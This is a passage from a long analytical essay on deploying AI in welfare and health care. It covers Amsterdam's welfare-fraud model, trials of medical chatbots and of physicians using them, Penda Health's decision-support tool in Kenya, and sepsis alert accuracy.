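In mid-2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than before and was no better at finding real problems. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found a bias against parents, which the city had not checked for and the reweighting had made worse.

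A higher cut-off would probably have prevented the extra investigations, since the model was trained on data in which problems were far too common. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and with so few applications, chance may have played a part. The comparison with caseworkers is also unreliable, because accounts of it conflict. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model, but in Lighthouse's account the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two.

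The project team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. But mistakes now affected real applicants, and the pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, could not rule out that the model discriminated. In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot, and later said he would have found such bias very difficult to justify. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

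### Five ways to leave out the setting

Amsterdam did much of what researchers on fair machine learning recommend. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) had argued that the field's usual method was at fault. Computer scientists learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and leave out everything else, which leads them into five traps when the goal is social.

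The *framing trap* is to model only part of the system that has to be fair. A developer may guarantee that a risk score for defendants keeps racial disparity below some level, but if judges only sometimes follow the score, the guarantee may not hold for their decisions. The *portability trap* is to assume that what works in one place will work in another. French engineers designed lights and generators that failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villages would share a generator or pay for electricity.

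Developers fall into the *formalism trap* when they treat a formula as the full meaning of a social concept. Firing someone because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal. A formula based only on outcomes would treat both cases the same. The *ripple effect trap* is overlooking how a new tool changes the people and values around it. A score for the risk of reoffending may lead judges to give more weight to that risk in sentencing and less to rehabilitation. The *solutionism trap* is failing to consider that the best answer may not be technology. If defendants miss court mainly because they are poor, paying their fares might do more good than predicting who will fail to appear.

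Selbst and colleagues doubt that methods for distribution shift can solve the portability problem, because these methods represent a new setting only as a change in the statistics of inputs and labels. No choice of the set U in the robustness formula would have made "investigation worthy" mean the same thing to every caseworker. They propose modeling people and institutions too, but concede that modeling all of them would lose the benefits of abstraction. They recommend drawing the boundary to include at least one technical and one social element, which is manageable but leaves open which social element matters most.

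*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applies the traps to AI safety and suggests considering them in reverse order, starting with whether a technical solution is worth designing at all. That question came late in Amsterdam, where members of the elected city council learned of the project only in the month scheduled for its pilot.

### When people disagree about what is safe

More data would not have settled which measure of fairness Amsterdam should use. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that the word "safe" is often vague in the same way. The paper starts from an old puzzle. If you remove grains of sand from a heap one at a time, at which grain does it stop being a heap?

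Some philosophers hold that there is an exact answer to where the line falls, but we don't know it. Applied to AI, this suggests that a machine could learn what people want by observing enough of their choices. Others hold that even complete knowledge of the world would not settle where the line falls, because there are many equally good ways to draw it. Dobbe and colleagues connect this view with critics who reject certain systems outright, such as face recognition. A third group holds that the line falls wherever a community agrees to put it, which leaves open whose agreement counts.

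In practice, it matters whether a standard exists that the machine has yet to learn (*normative uncertainty*) or people have not agreed on one (*normative indeterminacy*). Measurement reduces the uncertainty. For indeterminacy, Dobbe and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of options that are "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equal, yet the choice between them may matter a great deal. Chang wrote about a single person's choices. When several groups with different interests and unequal power are involved, the choice becomes political, and Dobbe and colleagues want developers to make room for deliberation and dissent.

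Amsterdam had such a dispute in March 2022, when its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, asked the city to abandon the experiment. The council argued that running an algorithm over every application was disproportionate because only around 3 percent were fraudulent. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Both sides could have accepted all of these figures and still disagreed about whether to continue the experiment.

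Part of the dispute was factual, though. Council members feared that the model would discriminate, and the pilot gave them reason to. If the pilot had halved the number of needless investigations, some members might have changed their minds, although De Koning doubted that the whole council would ever have agreed. Measurement can narrow a dispute like this one, but it can't determine how many needless home visits are worth €2.4 million. Engineers who choose a cut-off that assumes an answer are making a political decision, even if they don't realize it.

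### How far an audit can correct a target

Obermeyer's case supports a more optimistic view that a wrong target is a technical fault, which technical people can find and repair. When the researchers told the manufacturer about their results, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training process, and the excess fell by 84 percent to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "label biases are fixable".

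Coston has since proposed a general test. An auditor names one or more acceptable outcomes, such as university grades or a job after graduation, and one that the model must not be predicting, such as race. The model passes if

average loss on the forbidden outcome > average loss on each acceptable outcome

after adjusting its scores to each outcome, and by a margin that chance is unlikely to produce. In a trial on university admissions, the model passed for gender but not for race. A failure is inconclusive, and a pass is limited too. The health product could have passed such a test against race, since it was much better at predicting costs than at telling who was Black, and it would still have passed over sicker Black patients.

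Both methods work only if somebody thinks to compare the right groups. Obermeyer's team compared illness by race, but Amsterdam did not compare parents with other applicants. Both methods also need a better measure than the one in use. The hospital had diagnoses and blood tests. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody can observe true criminal behaviour. Courts have records of rearrest, but these also reflect where the police patrol. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Patients who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so the count may understate illness among the same people the cost target missed.

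Obermeyer and colleagues write that producing new labels takes "deep understanding of the domain". Their audit was technical work that drew on knowledge of how American patients do or don't get care. Hardly anyone disputes that a programme for the sickest patients should go to the sickest patients, but Amsterdam had no such agreement about its goal. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and opposed Smart Check, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare and had never applied. An audit of Smart Check's errors would not have suggested that target, because people who never apply do not appear in the data.

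## How the people using a model change its results

Even when a model predicts the right target accurately, the person using it can end up with the wrong answer, because the user decides what to tell the model and what to do with the reply. In Jackson's terms, a developer who relies on a model's medical examination score makes the domain assumptions that people will report the symptoms that matter and will recognise good advice.

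*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32 percent of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41 percent said a major reason was that they wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

### From the first message to the final answer

Bean and colleagues tested both assumptions in a randomised trial with 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

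Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. Three groups had to use a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which makes it possible to see where the right condition got lost:

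| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Somewhere in the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group, which had no chatbot, named a relevant condition in 47 percent of its answers, according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. People who used a chatbot did worse.

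The models in the second row lacked some information that those in the first row had, because users never typed it. Of the 16 users whose first message was incomplete, nine did not mention any more symptoms later. The other seven did, sometimes because the model asked. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow replies. The models also made mistakes of their own. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Another expanded on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the symptoms.

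Between the second row and the third, about half of the correct suggestions were lost. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34 percent, so users could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. One user explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

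Choosing the right course of action matters more for safety than naming the illness. Chatbot users chose the right one in fewer than 44.2 percent of cases, and the control group did about as well. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their condition was. The models alone chose the right one in only 56.3 percent of cases, so even a user who followed their advice exactly would often have chosen wrongly. The trial also found that chatbot users were worse at naming conditions than people with a search engine, but it did not test why.

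### Why examinations and simulated patients missed it

The researchers picked 236 exam questions about the same conditions to test whether an ordinary benchmark would have revealed the problem. The models' scores were higher than their users' results in almost every comparison. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while its users scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario. The two sets of results were also largely uncorrelated, so a developer could not correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount or use them to tell which scenarios would go badly.

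*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's description of a complaint and the clinical description in an examination question. Doctors close this gap by taking a history, which is a large part of their work. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched their final diagnosis in 66 cases.

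Having a second language model play the patient is cheaper than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues tried this with 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time and chose the right care 57.3 percent of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did.

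The simulation was also a poor guide to which scenarios were hard for real users. When simulated patients did ten percentage points better at choosing care in one scenario than in another, real users did only two or three points better. For naming conditions, the simulated and real results were unrelated. A likely reason is that a model playing a patient has much the same medical knowledge as the model giving advice, so it passes on the details a doctor would want. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a paper on training assistants with simulated users, notes that such simulators write in a predictable, cooperative and well-structured way.

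The problem also occurs outside medicine. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers of an online shop with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The measured success of the shop's AI agent varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones, and they represented speakers of African American and Indian English least accurately.

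*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 real participants and found that more capable models did not reliably behave more like real users. Simulated users also rated the service more favourably than people did. A developer can still use simulated users to find crude faults quickly, since a chatbot that fails a clear and patient customer will probably fail a confused one too. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real people before release.

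### Whether newer models have closed the gap

All three models in the trial date from 2024, and people now use much stronger ones. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on benchmarks but left open whether users would benefit. The participants were also acting, so none of them had the headache or was frightened by it.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with the models of late 2026, so we don't know whether the whole gap has narrowed. There is better evidence on the first part of the gap, the missing symptoms. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,917 people who described their own symptoms to a Google chatbot in the Fitbit app. For one group, the chatbot worked like an ordinary one, and users decided what to mention. For the other four, it had instructions to draw out more information before giving its final list of possible diagnoses.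 Some of these versions used the standard questions medical students learn, and others made up their own.

The researchers then checked whether the chatbot's top five suggestions included the diagnosis that participants had received from a health professional. The versions that interviewed people were, on average, about 28 percent more accurate than the user-led one, with no significant difference between standard and improvised questions. Clinicians who read the same conversations were less accurate than the chatbot, which ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. Since interviewing people improved accuracy, a good part of the first loss seems to come from how developers set up the conversation, which they can fix.

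However, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what the user concluded from it. In the British trial, users' conclusions left out about half of the chatbot's correct suggestions. Another study gives some reason to doubt that users can judge the help they get. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), 802 American adults prepared for a clinic visit with versions of a chatbot that differed only in their hidden instructions. A version with structured instructions did better than one with minimal instructions, but users' and clinicians' ratings of the help were not significantly correlated.

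Researchers have tested more recent models without users, and they disagree about the results. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change, mostly towards less urgent care, if the patient mentioned that friends or family were playing down the symptoms.

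The 52 percent comes from only four cases and their variations, in a format where the model had to answer with a letter from A to D and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the basic version of those cases on six other recent models. With the original format, the models underestimated 17 percent of the emergencies. When they answered in ordinary prose, the figure rose to 50 percent, but every underestimate told the patient to see a doctor the same day, one level below "emergency department now" in the scoring. Many prose answers also told the patient to go to hospital if some further sign was present. A patient could check for the sign and reply, but a test that ends after one message cannot include that exchange in the score.

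In a separate asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when it answered in words, but in none of 25 when it had to choose a lettered option. Neither format involved a patient, so the results don't show what a person with asthma would have done.

### When the user is an expert

*Human-AI Collaboration in Clinical Reasoning* starts from an earlier American study in which a language model working alone made better diagnoses than clinicians who used it. This was discouraging because doctors know which symptoms matter and might be expected to get more out of a model than other users.

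Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, report a more favourable case. They built a system called CORA, which searches guidelines and a textbook on skin disease, answers a question and shows the passages it relied on. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

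*Over-reliance* means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. Measuring it requires looking at the decisions where the doctor and the machine disagreed and one of them was right. The wrong answers were CORA's own mistakes, not ones the researchers had planted.

| Before the doctor saw the advice | Doctor's view of the passages | Decisions | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right | At least one supports the answer | 121 | 77% |
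| Doctor wrong, CORA right | None supports it | 50 | 34% |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong | At least one supports the answer | 23 | 35% |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong | None supports it | 25 | 92% |

Doctors gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a passage seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when none did. The numbers are small, and the doctors decided what counted as support, so the passages may not have caused the change of mind. A doctor who was already wavering might have been more likely to see support in them.

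It was reasonable to trust a supported answer. On the questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 93 percent of the time when most of them saw a supporting passage and 66 percent of the time when they did not. Most of the errors the doctors missed were wrong answers that appeared to have a supporting passage.

Over-reliance was also the smaller problem in this study. Doctors who had been right accepted 17 wrong answers from CORA, while doctors who had been wrong rejected 61 right ones. The counts imply that CORA was correct in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent, so the doctors would have scored higher by always copying it. This is weak evidence for leaving the doctor out, because CORA answered written questions in which somebody had already set out the relevant facts. The chatbots scored 94.9 percent under the same condition when they were tested without users. The doctors did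 not have to question a patient, and they worked without the interruptions and time pressure of a clinic, which studies in Kenya have since examined.

### Why people make poor backups

Organisations that worry about a model's mistakes often have a person check its output. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained the problem with this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they regard people as unreliable, but then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

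Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to monitoring an automated system and taking over when something goes wrong. Even a motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Operators who rarely do the task by hand lose the skill, but they need more skill than usual when they take over, because something unusual has gone wrong. If the designers installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operators, the operators have no good way of telling when one of its decisions is bad. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had this kind of job.

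Reading an answer from CORA is different from watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply to doctors, but the arguments about skill and checking do. The study was also easier for the doctors than everyday use would be, because they had to commit to an answer before they saw CORA's, and because CORA was wrong in one decision out of eight, often enough to keep them alert. If a better model were wrong once in 200 questions, a doctor who asked it 20 questions a day would meet one error every two working weeks on average, after many days in which agreeing was right.

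The better model is still safer. If doctors catch two thirds of the first model's errors and none of the second's, about 42 errors get through in 1,000 questions with the first and 5 with the second. But the doctors are then no longer a safeguard, and a hospital that assumes they will catch two thirds of the second model's errors would underestimate its risk by a factor of three.

Bainbridge recommended that operators practice, either by taking over the controls for part of a shift or by using a simulator. She thought the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, might require the most training. Chanda and colleagues suggest changes to the software, such as a warning when the search found only weak evidence, or a label that distinguishes a passage that proves the answer from one that is only about the same disease. They have not yet tested whether either change helps.

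### Harm that builds up over months

A single conversation can produce a wrong diagnosis, but other harms develop over long use, and a test that scores one reply at a time may miss them. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for harms that develop this way in 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which an AI system had harmed a child or plausibly could have. Most of the reports (1,143) came from the OECD's incident monitor, and the rest came from two smaller databases.

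Two researchers read each report and recorded the kind of harm to the child, any harm to society and the one failure most directly involved. The failures fell into these groups:

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and handling of data | 59 | 4% |

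The argument about long use rests mainly on one case. A fourteen-year-old boy talked for several months with a companion chatbot on the service Character.AI, and died by suicide in 2024. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single reply breaks a safety rule. Telling a teenager once that the chatbot has missed him is harmless, but telling him every night may help to make him dependent on it, and a filter that checks each reply separately will pass every one. They recommend evaluating whole sessions, letting guardians see something of how the child uses the product, and requiring the product to bring in help when a child mentions self-harm.

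The reasoning is sound, but Jiao and colleagues did not count how many of the incidents followed this course. The closest figure is 146 incidents in which they named over-reliance or a misleadingly human design as the main failure. Incident databases are also a poor source of evidence on slow harm, because most reports begin with a journalist, a lawsuit or a regulator, and these respond to events that are sudden, shocking or illegal. A child who gradually stops seeing friends rarely becomes a news story, so the databases probably understate the kind of harm that is the paper's main concern. They also don't record how many children used a product without harm, so nobody can calculate a rate from them.

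The 59 percent figure is also uncertain because the two researchers did not always agree on the main failure. On a sample of 150 reports, their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. By convention that is just enough for tentative conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues treat these findings as provisional. Deciding which failure was the main one also involves a judgement about who should have prevented the harm. For example, when Snap's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to thirteen-year-olds, the researchers attributed the failure to deployment, though a model that took the user's age into account might have prevented it.

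In another case, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude pictures of girls at their school. Jiao and colleagues class this as misuse, but write that the decisive control was over what the image generator would produce. They class an incident at a school near Baltimore as a model failure because a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, but it became serious only because armed police handcuffed him before anyone had checked. The table counts incidents by what the researchers saw as the most immediate failure, but the easiest fix may be elsewhere.

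Testing for gradual harm before release is harder than testing a diagnosis. A session-level test needs someone to hold long conversations with the model, and it would be unethical to give lonely fourteen-year-olds a companion chatbot for six months to see which of them became dependent. Researchers could use simulated teenagers instead, but these would have to change over those months as real teenagers do, and simulated patients have already failed to match real adults in a single conversation.

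## How workplaces act on a model's output

The doctors who tested CORA only had to choose an answer on a screen. In a working clinic, a model's advice helps a patient only when it changes what staff do. Vyonne Njeri, who works at a clinic in Nairobi, once saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow notice then appeared on her computer, advising her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that the boy would have gone home if the notice had not appeared.

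The advice arrived while the boy was still in the room. Njeri saw it and believed it, and she had a stethoscope and a specialist to send him to. His condition would not have cleared up by itself. If any of these conditions had been missing, the same output would have changed nothing. Losses at each step compound. If advice gets past each of five such steps 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of it makes a difference to a patient (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

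### Why clinicians ignored good advice

Njeri is a clinical officer. In Kenya, clinical officers have a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. She works for Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and displays the model's comments.

In the first version of the tool, introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4 to 47 percent of visits over eight months. Clinicians who felt sure of a case often didn't ask for advice, so the tool could not catch their mistakes in those cases.

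Clinicians who asked a model for advice often did not act on it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which a clinician had pressed a button to request advice. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99 percent of the visits, but the clinician changed nothing in 62 percent of them.

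Some of the model's advice did not suit the clinics, such as tests they could not do and drugs they did not stock. The model treated a blood oxygen level of 95 percent as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where normal levels are lower because the air is thinner. It also interpreted "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Such mistakes were uncommon, but clinicians told interviewers that they had lost confidence in the tool because of them, which probably made its good advice less effective.

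Reviewers judged that clinicians acted on 22 percent of the helpful advice and 58 percent of the harmful advice. This gap is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it appears, because clinicians who never changed their decisions would produce a gap in the same direction. When the researchers re-examined the cases they had classed as major safety concerns, most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who changed nothing was counted as following harmful advice in such a case, but as ignoring good advice if the model had offered a useful correction.

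### What Penda changed

In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that checks every visit automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company arrived at it.

Deciding when to run the check was the hardest part. Penda first considered running it when a patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. The final version runs whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, and moves on to another. In testing, closing one warning could set off a new check of a half-written note, which produced another warning, a loop the engineers had to stop before release.

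The result of each check appears as a traffic light. Green means no concern. Yellow is a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can overrule. Early designs had only the red pop-up, so they left out many useful but less urgent suggestions. Penda also added a green tick after noticing that clinicians sat waiting in case a warning was still coming.

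Penda set the boundaries between the colours mostly by writing instructions and examples for the model. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, always trigger red, because a clinician can hardly choose tests without them. Gaps in the patient's history triggered red too often at first. These alerts were reasonable, but dealing with all of them would have required a very different way of working. Penda relaxed the rule because it was worried about *alert fatigue*, in which people start to ignore warnings because too many are false or unimportant.

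After launch, Penda's staff sat with clinicians at every clinic and found that responses came too late to be useful when many clinicians used the tool at once. This problem had not appeared in testing. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda had also chosen GPT-4o partly for its speed, judging that a slower model with better reasoning would help less.

An infant died during this first month, after a visit for vomiting and fever. The child's blood oxygen was low, and the tool had generated several red alerts that recommended giving oxygen and checking the child's breathing again. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably and the system did not record whether anyone had acknowledged them.

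Penda measured uptake by the share of visits in which the last check was still red. For comparison, it ran the tool silently for clinicians who did not have it. At first the share was 35 to 40 percent in both groups. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, discussed real cases in training sessions, and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. It also asked clinicians who wrote their notes after the patient left to write them during the visit instead. The share fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among those without it.

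### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda had first released the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, so Korom and colleagues could compare visits with and without it, 39,849 in all. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which group they came from. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35 percent of visits without the tool and 29 percent with it, and treatment errors in about 57 and 49 percent.

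During the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4 percent, which could have been chance. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching for the later improvement, but Penda had also fixed the speed problems and adjusted the warnings by then, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the coaching from the effects of those changes.

The physicians judged notes rather than patients, so a clinician who asked a question but did not record the answer would look careless. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. This matters most for errors in taking the patient's history, which fell by 32 percent. Pairs of physicians also agreed only moderately on what counted as an error. Since they did not know which group they were rating, their disagreements are more likely to have obscured a difference between the groups than created one. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the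 analysis.

The median visit also took longer with the tool (16.4 minutes against 13.0). When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8 percent of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, against 4.3 percent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about four in ten patients answered. Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of good care. Those who had been given inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for help elsewhere (7.9 percent against 12.3), perhaps because they had received the medicines they wanted.

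### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial of whether patients did better when clinicians had the tool. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to more advanced care, a missed diagnosis and death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases.

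The notes were better again. With the tool, the odds that the physicians found the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. (Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it doesn't.) Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be the model's own text. There was no clear gain on problems the researchers had picked out for separate study, such as antibiotic use for fever or the diagnosis of high blood pressure.

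Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). The raw odds of failure were 1.08 times as high with the tool, which suggests slight harm. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which suggests a benefit. Neither result is statistically clear.

The two can differ in direction because the share of patients who saw an officer with the tool differed between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. The trial's report does not give failure rates for each clinic, so the rates below are invented, but the patient numbers are real. Suppose treatment fails more often at Zimmerman, perhaps because its patients are sicker, and the tool prevents a quarter of failures at both clinics.

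| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 4% of 401 patients = 16.0 failures | 3% of 1,088 patients = 32.6 failures |
| Pipeline | 1% of 585 patients = 5.9 failures | 0.75% of 90 patients = 0.7 failures |
| Both together | 21.9 of 986 = 2.2% | 33.3 of 1,178 = 2.8% |

The tool helps at each clinic, but the combined figures make it look harmful because most of its patients went to the clinic where more treatments fail. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial dealt with it by fitting a model of roughly this form:

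log odds of failure = a + b × tool + u(clinic) + v(officer)

The variable "tool" is 1 for patients whose officer had the tool and 0 for the rest. The terms u and v let the overall failure rate differ by clinic and by officer, so b reflects the difference between patients in otherwise similar circumstances. The adjusted odds ratio is e raised to the power b.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate, because which clinic a patient visited has nothing to do with whether the tool works. It is still not evidence of a benefit, since the interval includes both no effect and a small harm. The data have other weaknesses. The researchers lost track of 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other, a difference of 32, which is larger than the difference in failures. The trial also began four days after Penda's earlier study ended, in the same network. Some officers without the tool may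 have used it for weeks beforehand and kept what they had learned, which would make the groups more alike.

### What happened to the red alerts

The reviewing physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in about 92 percent of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4 percent. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The physicians considered the clinician's response justified in only 28 percent of cases.

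Following only part of the advice can be sensible when some of it is impractical, but 716 cases were judged "not justified", which suggests that much of the loss was avoidable. The tool's advice was mostly good and clinicians could not overlook it, so its effect depended on whether they believed it and were able to act on it. Penda's earlier rollout had included incentives to use the tool, but none were added during the trial. The trial therefore measured the software's effect in routine care without a new campaign to promote it, and a clinic that also copied the coaching might get more out of it.

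### What the trial was too small to detect

The researchers had planned for enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 percent to 1 percent, which would be a very large effect for advice on a screen. Detecting a fall from 2 to 1.5 percent with the same certainty would take four to five times as many patients, or roughly 40,000. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that detecting modest effects on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000. They decided not to extend the trial.

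The trial is also weak evidence about rare harms. Reviewers attributed no deaths or hospital admissions to the tool among 4,693 patients, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,560 (at that rate, the chance of seeing no cases is 5 percent). Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so this upper limit would mean about 250 serious harms a year. Nothing suggests the real number is close to that, but the trial cannot rule it out.

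Even perfect advice might have made little difference to patients' outcomes. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients in primary care have conditions that clear up without much treatment. Correcting a wrong prescription for a cold removes an error, but the patient would have recovered anyway. The boy with the heart defect was unusual, and a trial has to include many patients with colds to find enough children like him.

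### Why most sepsis alerts are false

Red alerts at Penda were mostly right, partly because errors were common. The physicians in Korom and colleagues' study found a treatment error in 68 percent of visits that ended with the treatment still marked red. Most hospital alarms are designed to detect much rarer problems, such as sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software keeps patient records at many American hospitals, released a model that calculates every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

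In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Sepsis occurred in 6.6 percent of them. The model raised an alert in 33 percent of the stays with sepsis, a figure known as its *sensitivity*, and in 17 percent of the stays without it. The chance that a patient with an alert really has sepsis follows from Bayes' rule:

P(sepsis | alert) = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

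Here s is the sensitivity, f is the share of patients without sepsis who trigger an alert, and p is the share of all patients who get sepsis. In 1,000 stays, 66 involve sepsis, and the model flags 22 of these. It also flags 159 of the other 934. So 22 of its 181 alerts, or 12 percent, are true. On a ward where 1 percent of patients get sepsis, 2 percent of the same model's alerts would be true.

A correct alert is also of little use if the doctors already know that the patient has sepsis. Only 183 of the 6,971 flagged stays at Michigan involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to look into 38 alerts to find one such patient. Epic disputed the findings, and part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. A researcher at the University of Michigan objected, in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than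 claimed*, that Epic had relied on billing codes.

### What has changed in the sepsis model

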